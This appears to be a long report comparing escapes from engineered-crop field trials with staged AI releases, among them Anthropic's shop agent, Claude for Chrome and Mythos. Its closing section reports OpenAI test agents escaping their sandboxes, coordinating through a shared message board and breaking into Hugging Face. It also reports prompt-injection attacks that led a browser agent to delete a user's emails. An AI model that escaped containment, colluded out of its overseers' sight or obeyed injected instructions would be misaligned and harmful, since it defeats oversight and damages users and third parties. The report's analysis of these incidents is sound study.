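| 2004 | Bt10 corn | Misidentified seed | Third-party testing |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 601 | Not determined | Third-party testing |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 604 | Not determined | Third-party testing |
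| 2008 | Event 32 corn | Under investigation in 2008 | Developer testing |

Six cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and StarLink was already on sale. Among the other five, outsiders still detected three.

Dow found Event 32, an insect-resistant corn it had developed, in three lines of its own commercial seed. Farmers had planted about 72,000 acres in 2006 and 2007 with seed containing traces of it. Dow gave USDA its test for Event 32, but the department thought the test might miss the low levels it expected in commercial seed.

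### Bt10 corn, 2004: the wrong seed under an approved name

In the early 1990s, a predecessor of the seed company Syngenta inserted the same insect-resistance gene into several corn plants. The gene ended up at a different place in each plant's DNA. Regulators call each such insertion an event and approve it separately. EPA registered one event, Bt11, for sale in 1996. Syngenta judged another, Bt10, unsuitable for the market, but mislabelled some seed containers and then bred and sold Bt10 as Bt11.

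EPA's *Consent Agreement* with Syngenta lists 1,037 sales or other distributions of Bt10 between February 2002 and June 2004. According to GAO, farmers may have planted as many as 37,000 acres of it, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the country's annual corn acreage.

Accounts of the discovery differ. GMWatch's *US launches probe into sales of unapproved transgenic corn* credits one of Syngenta's seed manufacturers, which tried to use the seed in breeding experiments and told Syngenta it was not Bt11. In GMWatch's *Illegal corn went worldwide*, Syngenta says it learned of the problem when it updated its equipment to run DNA tests. GAO's table fits the first account. In both accounts, people working with the seed noticed the mistake, not inspectors.

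Syngenta's earlier tests detected the insecticidal protein, which is identical in Bt10 and Bt11, so Bt10 passed as Bt11 for about four years. A field inspector would probably have missed the error too, since nothing about the plants gave reason to doubt the label.

Syngenta wrote to EPA on 15 December 2004. By 7 January it had found Bt10 in two breeding lines, and by the end of that month in three more. It eventually gave the agency more than a thousand pages of documents. The maximum penalty for its 1,053 violations was $6,071,500, but EPA cut this by 75 per cent, to $1,517,875, because the company had reported itself. USDA fined it a further $375,000. GAO lists the case in its table as third-party detection, while EPA treated it as self-reporting, because an outsider found the breach and Syngenta then reported it.

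Foreign governments took longer to get the means to test for themselves. *Public In the Dark as Illegal GE Corn Enters Food Supply*, by the anti-pesticide group PANNA, reports that EU member states voted on 12 April 2005 to block two US corn products used as feed until they could be tested. European and Japanese officials could not run the tests because Syngenta was reluctant to release the necessary data. A trade group later told GAO that US exporters had lost no significant market share because Syngenta paid for testing and for diverting any corn that tested positive.

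US regulators saw no health risk in a protein they had already approved. According to Swissinfo's *US authorities fine Syngenta over Bt10*, the European Food Safety Authority objected to Bt10's antibiotic-resistance gene, which it thought commercial crops should not contain. Syngenta replied that the gene was inactive.

### What each method detects and misses

Trial inspectors read records, interview staff, look around and take photographs. They can spot a missing border strip, a dirty harvester or a corn plant among soybeans, as they did at ProdiGene's sites. The same plant would be almost impossible to pick out in a cornfield, and no one can see whether pollen has carried a gene into a neighbour's crop. USDA officials told GAO in 2008 that they lacked the resources to develop genetic tests for the land around trials as part of routine inspections.

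Protein tests use antibodies that bind to one protein. In the simplest version, a tester grinds grain, adds liquid and dips in a paper strip, which shows a coloured line if the protein is present. The strips work at a grain elevator as well as in a laboratory. They miss an engineered plant that makes little or none of the protein in the part tested, and they cannot distinguish between two events that make the same protein.

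DNA tests usually use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the two ends of the stretch, and each cycle of heating and cooling can double the number of copies. After 30 cycles, one original stretch could in principle yield about a billion (2³⁰) copies, which is enough to detect easily.

A PCR test can identify different things depending on where its primers attach. Many engineered crops contain the same genetic switch, taken from the cauliflower mosaic virus. A test for this switch shows that a sample contains engineered material, but not which line it came from. An event-specific test uses one primer that attaches to the inserted DNA and another that attaches to the plant's own DNA beside it. It produces copies only if the insert sits at that exact place, so it can tell Bt10 from Bt11.

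A test for the common switch was still useful in rice when the LibertyLink lines escaped, because no engineered rice was on sale then. In US corn, which was 90 per cent engineered by 2013, a positive result would be routine. Neither kind of DNA test can detect engineered grain outside the sample.

Routine spraying with weedkiller revealed the Oregon wheat, but it reveals only herbicide-tolerant plants, and only when their survival is unexpected. Many US farmers grow approved soybeans that tolerate glyphosate, so a soybean from a trial could survive spraying without arousing suspicion.

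Developers must also report breaches. Their field crews can see events that might leave no trace by the next inspection, such as a storm flattening the plot or deer getting through the fence. Self-reporting fails when the developer doesn't notice the problem, as with Bt10, or chooses not to report it.

Regulators can fine developers that don't report a suspected breach promptly. In 2003, EPA fined a company $72,000 for not immediately reporting a test result that suggested an engineered pesticide had escaped from a trial in Hawaii. Later tests showed that the result was wrong, but the fine stood. The fine and the discount for Syngenta gave developers a financial reason to report a suspicion before confirming it.

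### Why outsiders often cannot test for trial crops

A laboratory needs both the DNA sequence at the edge of the insert and a reference sample to build an event-specific test. While a crop is still in trials, often only the developer has both. *The GM Contamination Register* (Price and Cotter, 2014) reports that most national regulators, and perhaps all, approve trials without requiring a test method. Scientists had event-specific tests for LibertyLink rice and for Bt63, an engineered Chinese rice, only after the contamination was discovered.

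Outsiders detect breaches more easily when the crop has no approved engineered varieties on the market, because any engineered DNA is then suspicious. In 2009, German authorities found unauthorised genetic material in linseed from Canada. It came from an engineered line called Triffid, which had received approval in the 1990s but never went on sale. Canada withdrew its registration in 2001, and people believed at the time that all known stocks had been destroyed.

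This may help explain why third parties found both LibertyLink lines. A buyer who suspected an engineered trait in corn would have needed the developer's help much sooner.

### The routine record of inspections and self-reports

GAO's six cases are a small part of the record. From January 2003 to August 2007, USDA logged 712 actual or possible violations against 6,983 permits and notifications. It classed 98 of them as possible releases into the environment. Of these, 33 involved animals, 17 involved weather, 16 involved seed or other plant parts that could grow elsewhere, 21 involved isolation distances or other controls on flowering, and 11 involved plants or their offspring that persisted after the trial. USDA concluded that none had caused environmental harm. Developers had reported most of these incidents themselves.

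Inspectors found fewer problems. In the 2005 to 2007 fiscal years, they examined trials under 489 permits and found 18 not in compliance (about 4 per cent). They also made 754 inspections of trials under notifications and found 17 violations (about 2 per cent). USDA inspected only about a third of the notification trials, choosing them partly by size, crop and the developer's past conduct.

More recent inspections have found problems more often. Grant (2026), in *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates*, reports 505 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, of which 45 found noncompliance, or about 9 per cent. APHIS sent 128 notices of noncompliance that year, 45 after inspections and 83 after self-reports and reviews of records. Most problems were with paperwork, including 70 late or missing reports, but 11 were unauthorised releases or plantings in unauthorised areas.

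The rise from 2–4 per cent to 9 per cent may reflect changes in the rules, the mix of trials or the inspectors' standards rather than more careless developers. APHIS is also inspecting less than it did a few years ago. JD Supra reports more than 660 inspections in 2022, with 88 per cent compliance, and *USDA APHIS safeguards US agriculture in 2023* reports more than 700 the next year.

### How high compliance and costly breaches can coexist

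Inspectors mainly check how a trial is run. A trial complies if the gap around it is wide enough, its machines are clean and its records are complete, even if wind has carried pollen beyond the required distance. A field inspection can also miss a mistake made elsewhere, such as in a seed store.

USDA authorised field trials under more than 13,000 permits and notifications from 1987 to 2007. If even 2 per cent of these involved a breach, that would be more than 260.

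Serious escapes could be much rarer than that and still matter. Suppose inspectors visit 1,243 trials, the sum of the two totals for 2005 to 2007, and find no serious escape, even though each visit would certainly reveal one. If the true rate were 1 in 415, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 1/415)¹²⁴³, or about 5 per cent. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence against any lower rate. At the 848 locations that developers planted in 2025, a rate of 1 in 415 would mean about two serious escapes a year. Real inspections miss some escapes, so they rule out even less.

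Most violations cost little or nothing beyond the paperwork, but one line of rice led to a settlement of up to $750 million. A compliance rate counts a late report and a contaminated seed supply as one violation each, so it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

### What auditors found

USDA's inspector general, who audits the department's own agencies, has twice examined how well APHIS keeps track of trials. For *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005), auditors visited 91 test sites in 22 states. They saw relatively few violations but found that APHIS sometimes knew only the state and county where a developer planned to plant. The agency also approved notifications without reading the developer's plan for containing the crop. If inspectors chose a site to visit, the developer could simply describe the plan to them.

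In 2003, inspectors did not complete the five growing-season visits that APHIS had promised for each trial of a drug-producing crop. At one site, they also missed the checks due after harvest and so did not detect a violation. Two large harvests of drug crops were stored at trial sites for more than a year without the agency's knowledge. Auditors also found 11 violations that were missing from the agency's compliance database, including one that APHIS had acted on.

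Ten years later, the agency had carried out 25 of the audit's 28 recommendations, but some of the same weaknesses remained. USDA Office of Inspector General (2015) compared 599 permits and notifications for the 2013 fiscal year with the planting reports that APHIS received. In 14 cases, the developer planted a crop and never reported it. In another 39, the report was late, and 29 of these arrived only after the auditors asked for a list of plantings. Six came more than a year after planting, when there was no longer a crop to inspect. APHIS chose sites for inspection from the plantings it knew about, so its compliance rate left out trials like these.

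The auditors also found that eight organisations accounted for 260 of the 391 permits and notifications with reported compliance issues between October 2011 and April 2014, and one of them accounted for 122. APHIS staff did not consult this history when they decided whether to approve new trials. Developers that run more trials can be expected to have more incidents, so the totals do not prove that these organisations were unusually careless. APHIS could still have used the totals to decide where to send inspectors.

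APHIS agreed with most of the recommendations and promised a new information system. Late reports of planting or release were still a problem in 2025, but the agency was at least recording them and counted 28 that year.

GAO found a similar lack of information about approved crops in 2016. USDA had little data on how often approved crops mixed with ordinary ones because it had generally not asked farmers. In a 2014 survey that included the question, organic growers reported very small losses overall. But the department had no comparable data from farmers who sell non-engineered crops under separate labels, although they farmed a much larger area than organic growers. Buyers often have a reason to test these crops, so such data could also help reveal escapes from trials.

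### A worldwide register of contamination

Two campaign groups, GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace International, set up a worldwide register of contamination by engineered crops in 2005 and added earlier cases back to 1997. No government keeps a worldwide count. By the end of 2013 the register contained 396 incidents in 63 countries. Price and Cotter found that nine cases of contamination involved lines that no country had authorised for commercial growing at the time, most of which were still in research or development.

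The campaigners' interest in finding contamination is a reason for caution, but their rules for including a case are fairly strict. The campaigners exclude findings based only on protein tests and generally require confirmation from a government, a developer or an accredited DNA laboratory. They remove a case if later evidence casts reasonable doubt on it.

The larger difficulty is that a single escape can appear in the register as many incidents. The register counts one incident for each engineered line found in a country in a given year, however many shipments contain it. LibertyLink rice accounted for 28 incidents in 2006 alone, as countries around the world began to test for it. Rice makes up about a third of the register, even though nobody was growing engineered rice commercially with official approval.

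The register also depends on where people test for contamination. About 60 per cent of incidents came from the European Union's alert system for food and feed. Germany, the United States, France and the United Kingdom recorded the most incidents, while the largest growers of engineered crops were the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada. Routine testing at European borders probably explains much of the difference. The 396 incidents are therefore a minimum for recorded contamination, and cannot show how often trials leak or which country contains them best.

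In some entries, outsiders discovered the breach first. In 2004, Greenpeace reported engineered papaya in farmers' fields in Thailand, and the government confirmed it. A state research station that was running field trials had also been selling ordinary papaya seed, and tests found engineered seed in one of its packets. The government ordered all engineered papaya destroyed, including the trial. European border checks were still finding engineered papaya in Thai exports in 2013.

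### Orange petunias, 2017

One of the longest-undetected escapes came to light after the plant scientist Teemu Teeri saw bright orange petunias in flower boxes at Helsinki's railway station in the summers of 2015 and 2016. Bashandy and Teeri (2017) explain in *Genetically engineered orange petunias on the market* that petunias do not naturally produce the pigment behind this colour, because one of their enzymes cannot process the necessary ingredient. Teeri knew this well because his laboratory had once engineered orange petunias with a gene from another flower.

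The two scientists obtained plants from the city's gardeners and bought seed online. Two varieties, Bonnie Orange and African Sunset, contained the unexpected pigment. The scientists then tested them for a corn gene that German researchers had put into petunias in 1987, and found it in both. The DNA around the gene closely matched a map that the German team had published. It was also identical in the two varieties, which suggested a common origin.

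The published map made this work much easier, because Bashandy and Teeri could use it to guess which sequences to look for and design matching primers without asking a company for anything. An outsider who suspected a secret trial line would not have had a map to work from.

Finland's food safety authority received the report of engineered petunias on 15 March 2017 (Tilli and Welling, *Report on the findings of genetically modified organisms*, 2017). Breeders in Europe and the United States later discarded thousands of plants from more than 20 varieties. Voorhuijzen and colleagues traced the engineered DNA to research at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne, which had included Germany's first outdoor trials of engineered plants in the early 1990s. Companies had also used the plants for breeding, and one was cleared to run a field trial in Florida (AgroPages, *GM petunia geneticist says modified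 ornamentals are likely to become more widespread*). Nobody had established how the petunias got from research into garden centres, so it is unclear whether they escaped from a trial. They may have been on sale for about ten years before Teeri noticed them.

Bashandy and Teeri said the petunias did no harm and concluded that containment can never be perfect. They also argued that regulation makes it too expensive to sell engineered plants with only modest benefits. As makers of such plants, they had an interest in lighter rules, but their evidence that the flowers were engineered does not depend on their argument about regulation.

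### Two readings of the record

Defenders of the trial system can point to thousands of trials with no known injury to people or animals. In four of GAO's six cases, the escaped material closely resembled crops that regulators had already reviewed, so they could judge the risk quickly. If an escape had caused severe illness soon after people ate the crop, doctors would probably have noticed a pattern.

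Critics reply that the authorities monitored too little to know whether unauthorised releases caused harm. GAO concluded in 2008 that the total number of such releases was unknown, and that USDA, EPA and FDA had no coordinated programme to monitor even approved crops for unwanted effects. A mild or rare reaction could go unnoticed if neither the patient nor the doctor knew that an unapproved protein was in the food. Investigators looked for allergies after StarLink because they already knew which protein to test for.

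The first reading is stronger on harm, and the second on the number of escapes. A lack of reported illness is reasonable evidence that familiar traits, in small amounts, did not cause common and serious disease. It is almost no evidence of how often genes left their plots, because a harmless escape makes no one ill. It also gives little reassurance about drug-producing crops, where even traces might matter more. When Price and Cotter reviewed the register in 2014, outsiders still had no way to test for the drug-producing crops that had already escaped.

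## Project Vend, Claude for Chrome and Claude Mythos Preview: AI releases limited by task or user

A US crop developer needs the government's permission to plant a regulated trial, whereas an AI company mostly decides for itself how to restrict a new agent and when to lift the restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted three releases in different ways in 2025 and 2026. One agent ran a shop in the company's office, another worked in the web browsers of 1,000 subscribers, and a model that was unusually good at hacking went only to selected organisations. The shop lost a small amount of money. Outsiders reportedly gained access to the hacking model on the day Anthropic announced it.

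### An agent in charge of an office shop

For about a month in spring 2025, a copy of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company conducted with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending machine business. The real shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying.

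Claudius had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the fridge. Its email tool could not send real messages. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, so a mistaken order went to people who knew about the experiment.

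The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was easily persuaded to lose money. It priced metal cubes below cost, handed out discount codes and gave some goods away. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although, as one of them pointed out, they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. It then announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

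On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when staff objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic could not explain what had set off the episode. Because Claudius's email was limited, the confused messages could not reach suppliers or the public.

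Customers saw most of these mistakes as they happened because they were talking directly to the agent. Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for the month's loss. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which it then set out to sell for less than it had paid.

### Newer models and an AI chief executive

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful business. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, a system for tracking customers, a web browser and a way to see what each item had cost. It also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius still could not pay for anything, so it had to go through a person before each purchase. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare, and Anthropic opened branches in its New York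 and London offices.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suggested that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, contrary to the National Academies' advice that crop developers combine methods with different weaknesses.

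Some of the remaining mistakes would have created legal problems. The two agents were ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague objected. A spending limit would not have stopped either offer.

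It is hard to say which change helped most, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions throughout, with no clear break between the phases. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Seventy journalists and a larger shop

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let a less familiar group of customers try the shop. The Wall Street Journal ran it in its newsroom for three weeks, beginning with the older version. Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius, until it announced a day when everything was free. Another invented a company rule against charging for goods, and all prices dropped to zero.

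Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either the limit did not apply to the order or a person approved it.

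The newer version, with Cash in charge, did better for a while. Then a journalist produced forged documents in which a board of directors had suspended Cash's authority. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations had filled the agent's context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and made the agent lose track of its goals. Anthropic also told the newspaper that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells.

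The newsroom trial cost little and exposed weaknesses that a few polite users had not found. But it was weak evidence of how often such a shop would fail in ordinary use, because the journalists were trying to make it fail.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also opened cafés run by agents and built in protections for the people its agents employ. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna's budget was 100 times the one in the newsroom, so the same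 kind of poor judgement could lose far more money. It could also affect employees who depended on the shop for their wages.

### Claude for Chrome: a browser agent for 1,000 people

Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome, a browser extension later renamed Claude in Chrome, on 26 August 2025. It lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user has already logged into. At first, only 1,000 subscribers to the premium Max plan could use it. Anthropic asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites.

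The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent reading it follows them instead of the user's. An agent with access to someone's inbox could delete the emails or forward them to a stranger, while an agent in the office shop could at worst waste the shop's money.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company tested the agent against prompt injection before the launch, using 123 test cases that covered 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in an "autonomous mode" that does not ask the user to confirm most actions. Without the new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email made to look like an employer's request said to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

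Anthropic then rewrote the agent's standing instructions, blocked it from some high-risk kinds of site and began testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. With safeguards in place, the attack success rate fell to 11.2 per cent. On a separate set of four browser-only attack types, such as instructions in parts of a page that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

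Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". If each attack independently had that chance of success, an agent that met ten of them would fall for at least one about 70 per cent of the time, which supports his judgement. But, as he acknowledged, Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. By default, users had to give the agent access to each site and approve risky actions such as purchases. These steps add protection only if users read the requests before clicking, and the tests did not measure whether they did.

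### How access widened

Anthropic expanded access to the extension from 1,000 users to every paying subscriber in less than four months. The dates up to December come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who could use it | What the agent could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and move between websites |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Carry on with long tasks while the user looks at another tab |
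| 29 September 2025 | Max subscribers still on the waiting list | Work across several tabs at once |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Run scheduled tasks, or carry out an approved plan without asking again |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Repeat a task that the user has recorded |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a test version | Act without the user's approval for each step |

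At each step, Anthropic gave the agent new abilities as well as new users. This is convenient for customers, but it makes problems harder to trace. If complaints had risen in late September, Anthropic would have had to work out whether the new users or the extra tabs had caused them.

Anthropic published test results as part of its reasoning for the November expansion. It built an automated attacker that combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment. It ran the attacker against four models, testing each with no added safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with improved safeguards. The figures show the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered.

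| Model | No added safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The November safeguards made a large difference to every model. The August safeguards, which had more than halved the attack success rate in the original tests, reduced it by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The first 1,000 users therefore had less protection than the launch figures suggested, at least against an attacker that could keep trying.

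The same thing happened to the November figures. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that by August 2026 no attack in the original test worked against the newest models, so the company retired that test. On a new test with stronger attacks from professional testers, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7 per cent of the time, about 12 times the rate Anthropic published for it that month. The newest models were tested with detectors scanning web content and a classifier checking each action. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

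Anthropic was confident enough in the results to let the classifier approve actions in place of the user, though users can still choose to approve them by hand. But a success rate is measured against a particular set of attacks, and each set so far has become outdated within about a year.

### What the pilot taught

Anthropic reasonably argued that it should test on real users because its own staff could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. By August 2026 it was training Claude on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use.

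Real use therefore taught Anthropic something its laboratory tests had missed, but it is hard to say how much, because the company did not publish how many attacks came from each source or an example of one that a pilot user encountered first. All the improvements it measured were in laboratory tests. The pilot probably also showed how people wanted to work with the agent. Anthropic had said it would use the pilot to design better permission controls, and by November users could approve a whole plan instead of one action at a time.

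Anthropic's announcements about Claude for Chrome describe no successful attack on a pilot user, but they also give no estimate of how many attacks users encountered. Attackers had little reason to write instructions targeting an extension with only 1,000 users. The lack of reported successful attacks could mean that the safeguards worked or that hardly anyone tested them.

Outsiders found at least one serious problem that was missed during the staged release. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that a researcher at Koi Security had found a flaw in the Chrome extension that could have let a website give Claude instructions as if they came from the user. Every paying subscriber had been able to install the extension since December. As with the engineered crops, outsiders were looking for different things than the developer was.

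### Claude Mythos Preview: a model for selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

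The ability to find weaknesses in software can be used to repair a program or attack it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, so it relied mainly on limiting who had access.

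Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had already used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws now took longer than finding them, and the software remained open to attack until people had done that work.

### Unauthorised access from the first day

On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model. They had gained access on the day of the announcement through a contractor's environment. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named.

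Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). It said it had found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The public learned of the outside access after two weeks, from a journalist's source rather than from Anthropic, which may have known sooner. That is much less than the years it took to find LibertyLink rice, but still slow for a model that runs on computers belonging to its developer and large cloud companies, where every request can leave a record. Detection was probably difficult because an outsider using a contractor's access can look like the contractor.

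Nobody has reported any harm. The group had used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If that is right, the outcome depended on what these people wanted to do. The restriction on who could use the model had already failed, and a criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws to exploit.

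### Wider access to models of this class

Anthropic kept the model available after the reported breach, and on 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new organisation had to meet security requirements before receiving access. These requirements address the risk from partners, but the reported breach had come through one of Anthropic's own contractors, and the announcement did not mention the breach.

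Anthropic was under pressure to move quickly because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools to defend themselves. Restricting access could therefore only delay the danger, and every month of delay also kept the model from defenders who were not on the list.

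In 2026 the US government also issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also involved in that year's evaluation-run incidents. The wider programme continued, and on 6 October Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to use Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. Members of Glasswing, which began as an invitation to about 50 organisations, moved to one of these levels.

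### Small budgets and long guest lists

The office shop's mistakes could do little damage, however many there were, because nearly all the losses came out of a small budget and a stock of snacks. Anthropic did not need to predict the tungsten cubes or the forged board minutes, because a spending cap limits the damage even from errors nobody has thought of, provided that someone enforces the cap and the harm can be measured in money.

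Limiting the number of users gives weaker protection. With 1,000 people on the Chrome pilot, at most 1,000 inboxes were at risk, but each person could still lose everything in theirs. With Mythos, limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of possible victims, since a single unauthorised user could attack companies outside the trial. Protection then depends on whether the organisation with the weakest security can keep unauthorised users out. StarLink's feed-only approval had a similar weakness, because it relied on every farmer and grain elevator to keep the corn out of food.

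The chance of at least one leak grows with the number of organisations, by the same formula as for crop trials. If each organisation had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the risk would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. To keep the risk at 39 per cent after the June expansion, each organisation's chance would have had to fall to about 0.25 per cent. Contractors add to the count even when they are not on the published list.

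Anthropic tested safeguards side by side in the laboratory, but none of these releases had an unrestricted comparison group, so nobody can say how much harm the restrictions prevented. Andon Labs could make this comparison cheaply for the shop by running two similar machines in similar offices, one with a purchase limit and one without, and comparing the losses. With Mythos, the comparison would mean giving the model to everyone, which would create the danger the restriction was meant to avoid.

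## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking the rules as early as May, but the company did not link its agents to the intrusion until nine days after it began.

### Isolated machines with a shared service

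The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove the attack worked.

Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that could reach the internet to fetch them. Many agents shared this service, so it connected sandboxes that were otherwise separate, much as one harvester can connect two distant fields.

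To measure full capability, OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers, standing instructions and action reviews that it uses in its products.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Some found flaws in the systems around them and got past the network limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

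### Three warnings before the intrusion

Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents on the package service | 60 before |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees unauthorised activity | 46 before |
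| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but the run continues | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage and begin repairs | 6 before |
| 7 July | Tests resume | 4 before |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 after |
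| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 after |

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the package service as a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

The alert on 27 June came from a tool that monitors OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the run did not have to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious because a hacking test produces activity that looks like an attack.

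The agents then used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the login that the agents had shared, and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board existed, and the rebuild did not change the model. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

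OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. As with StarLink, people who could have intervened had some of the evidence well before the public heard of a breach.

### How the two companies made the connection

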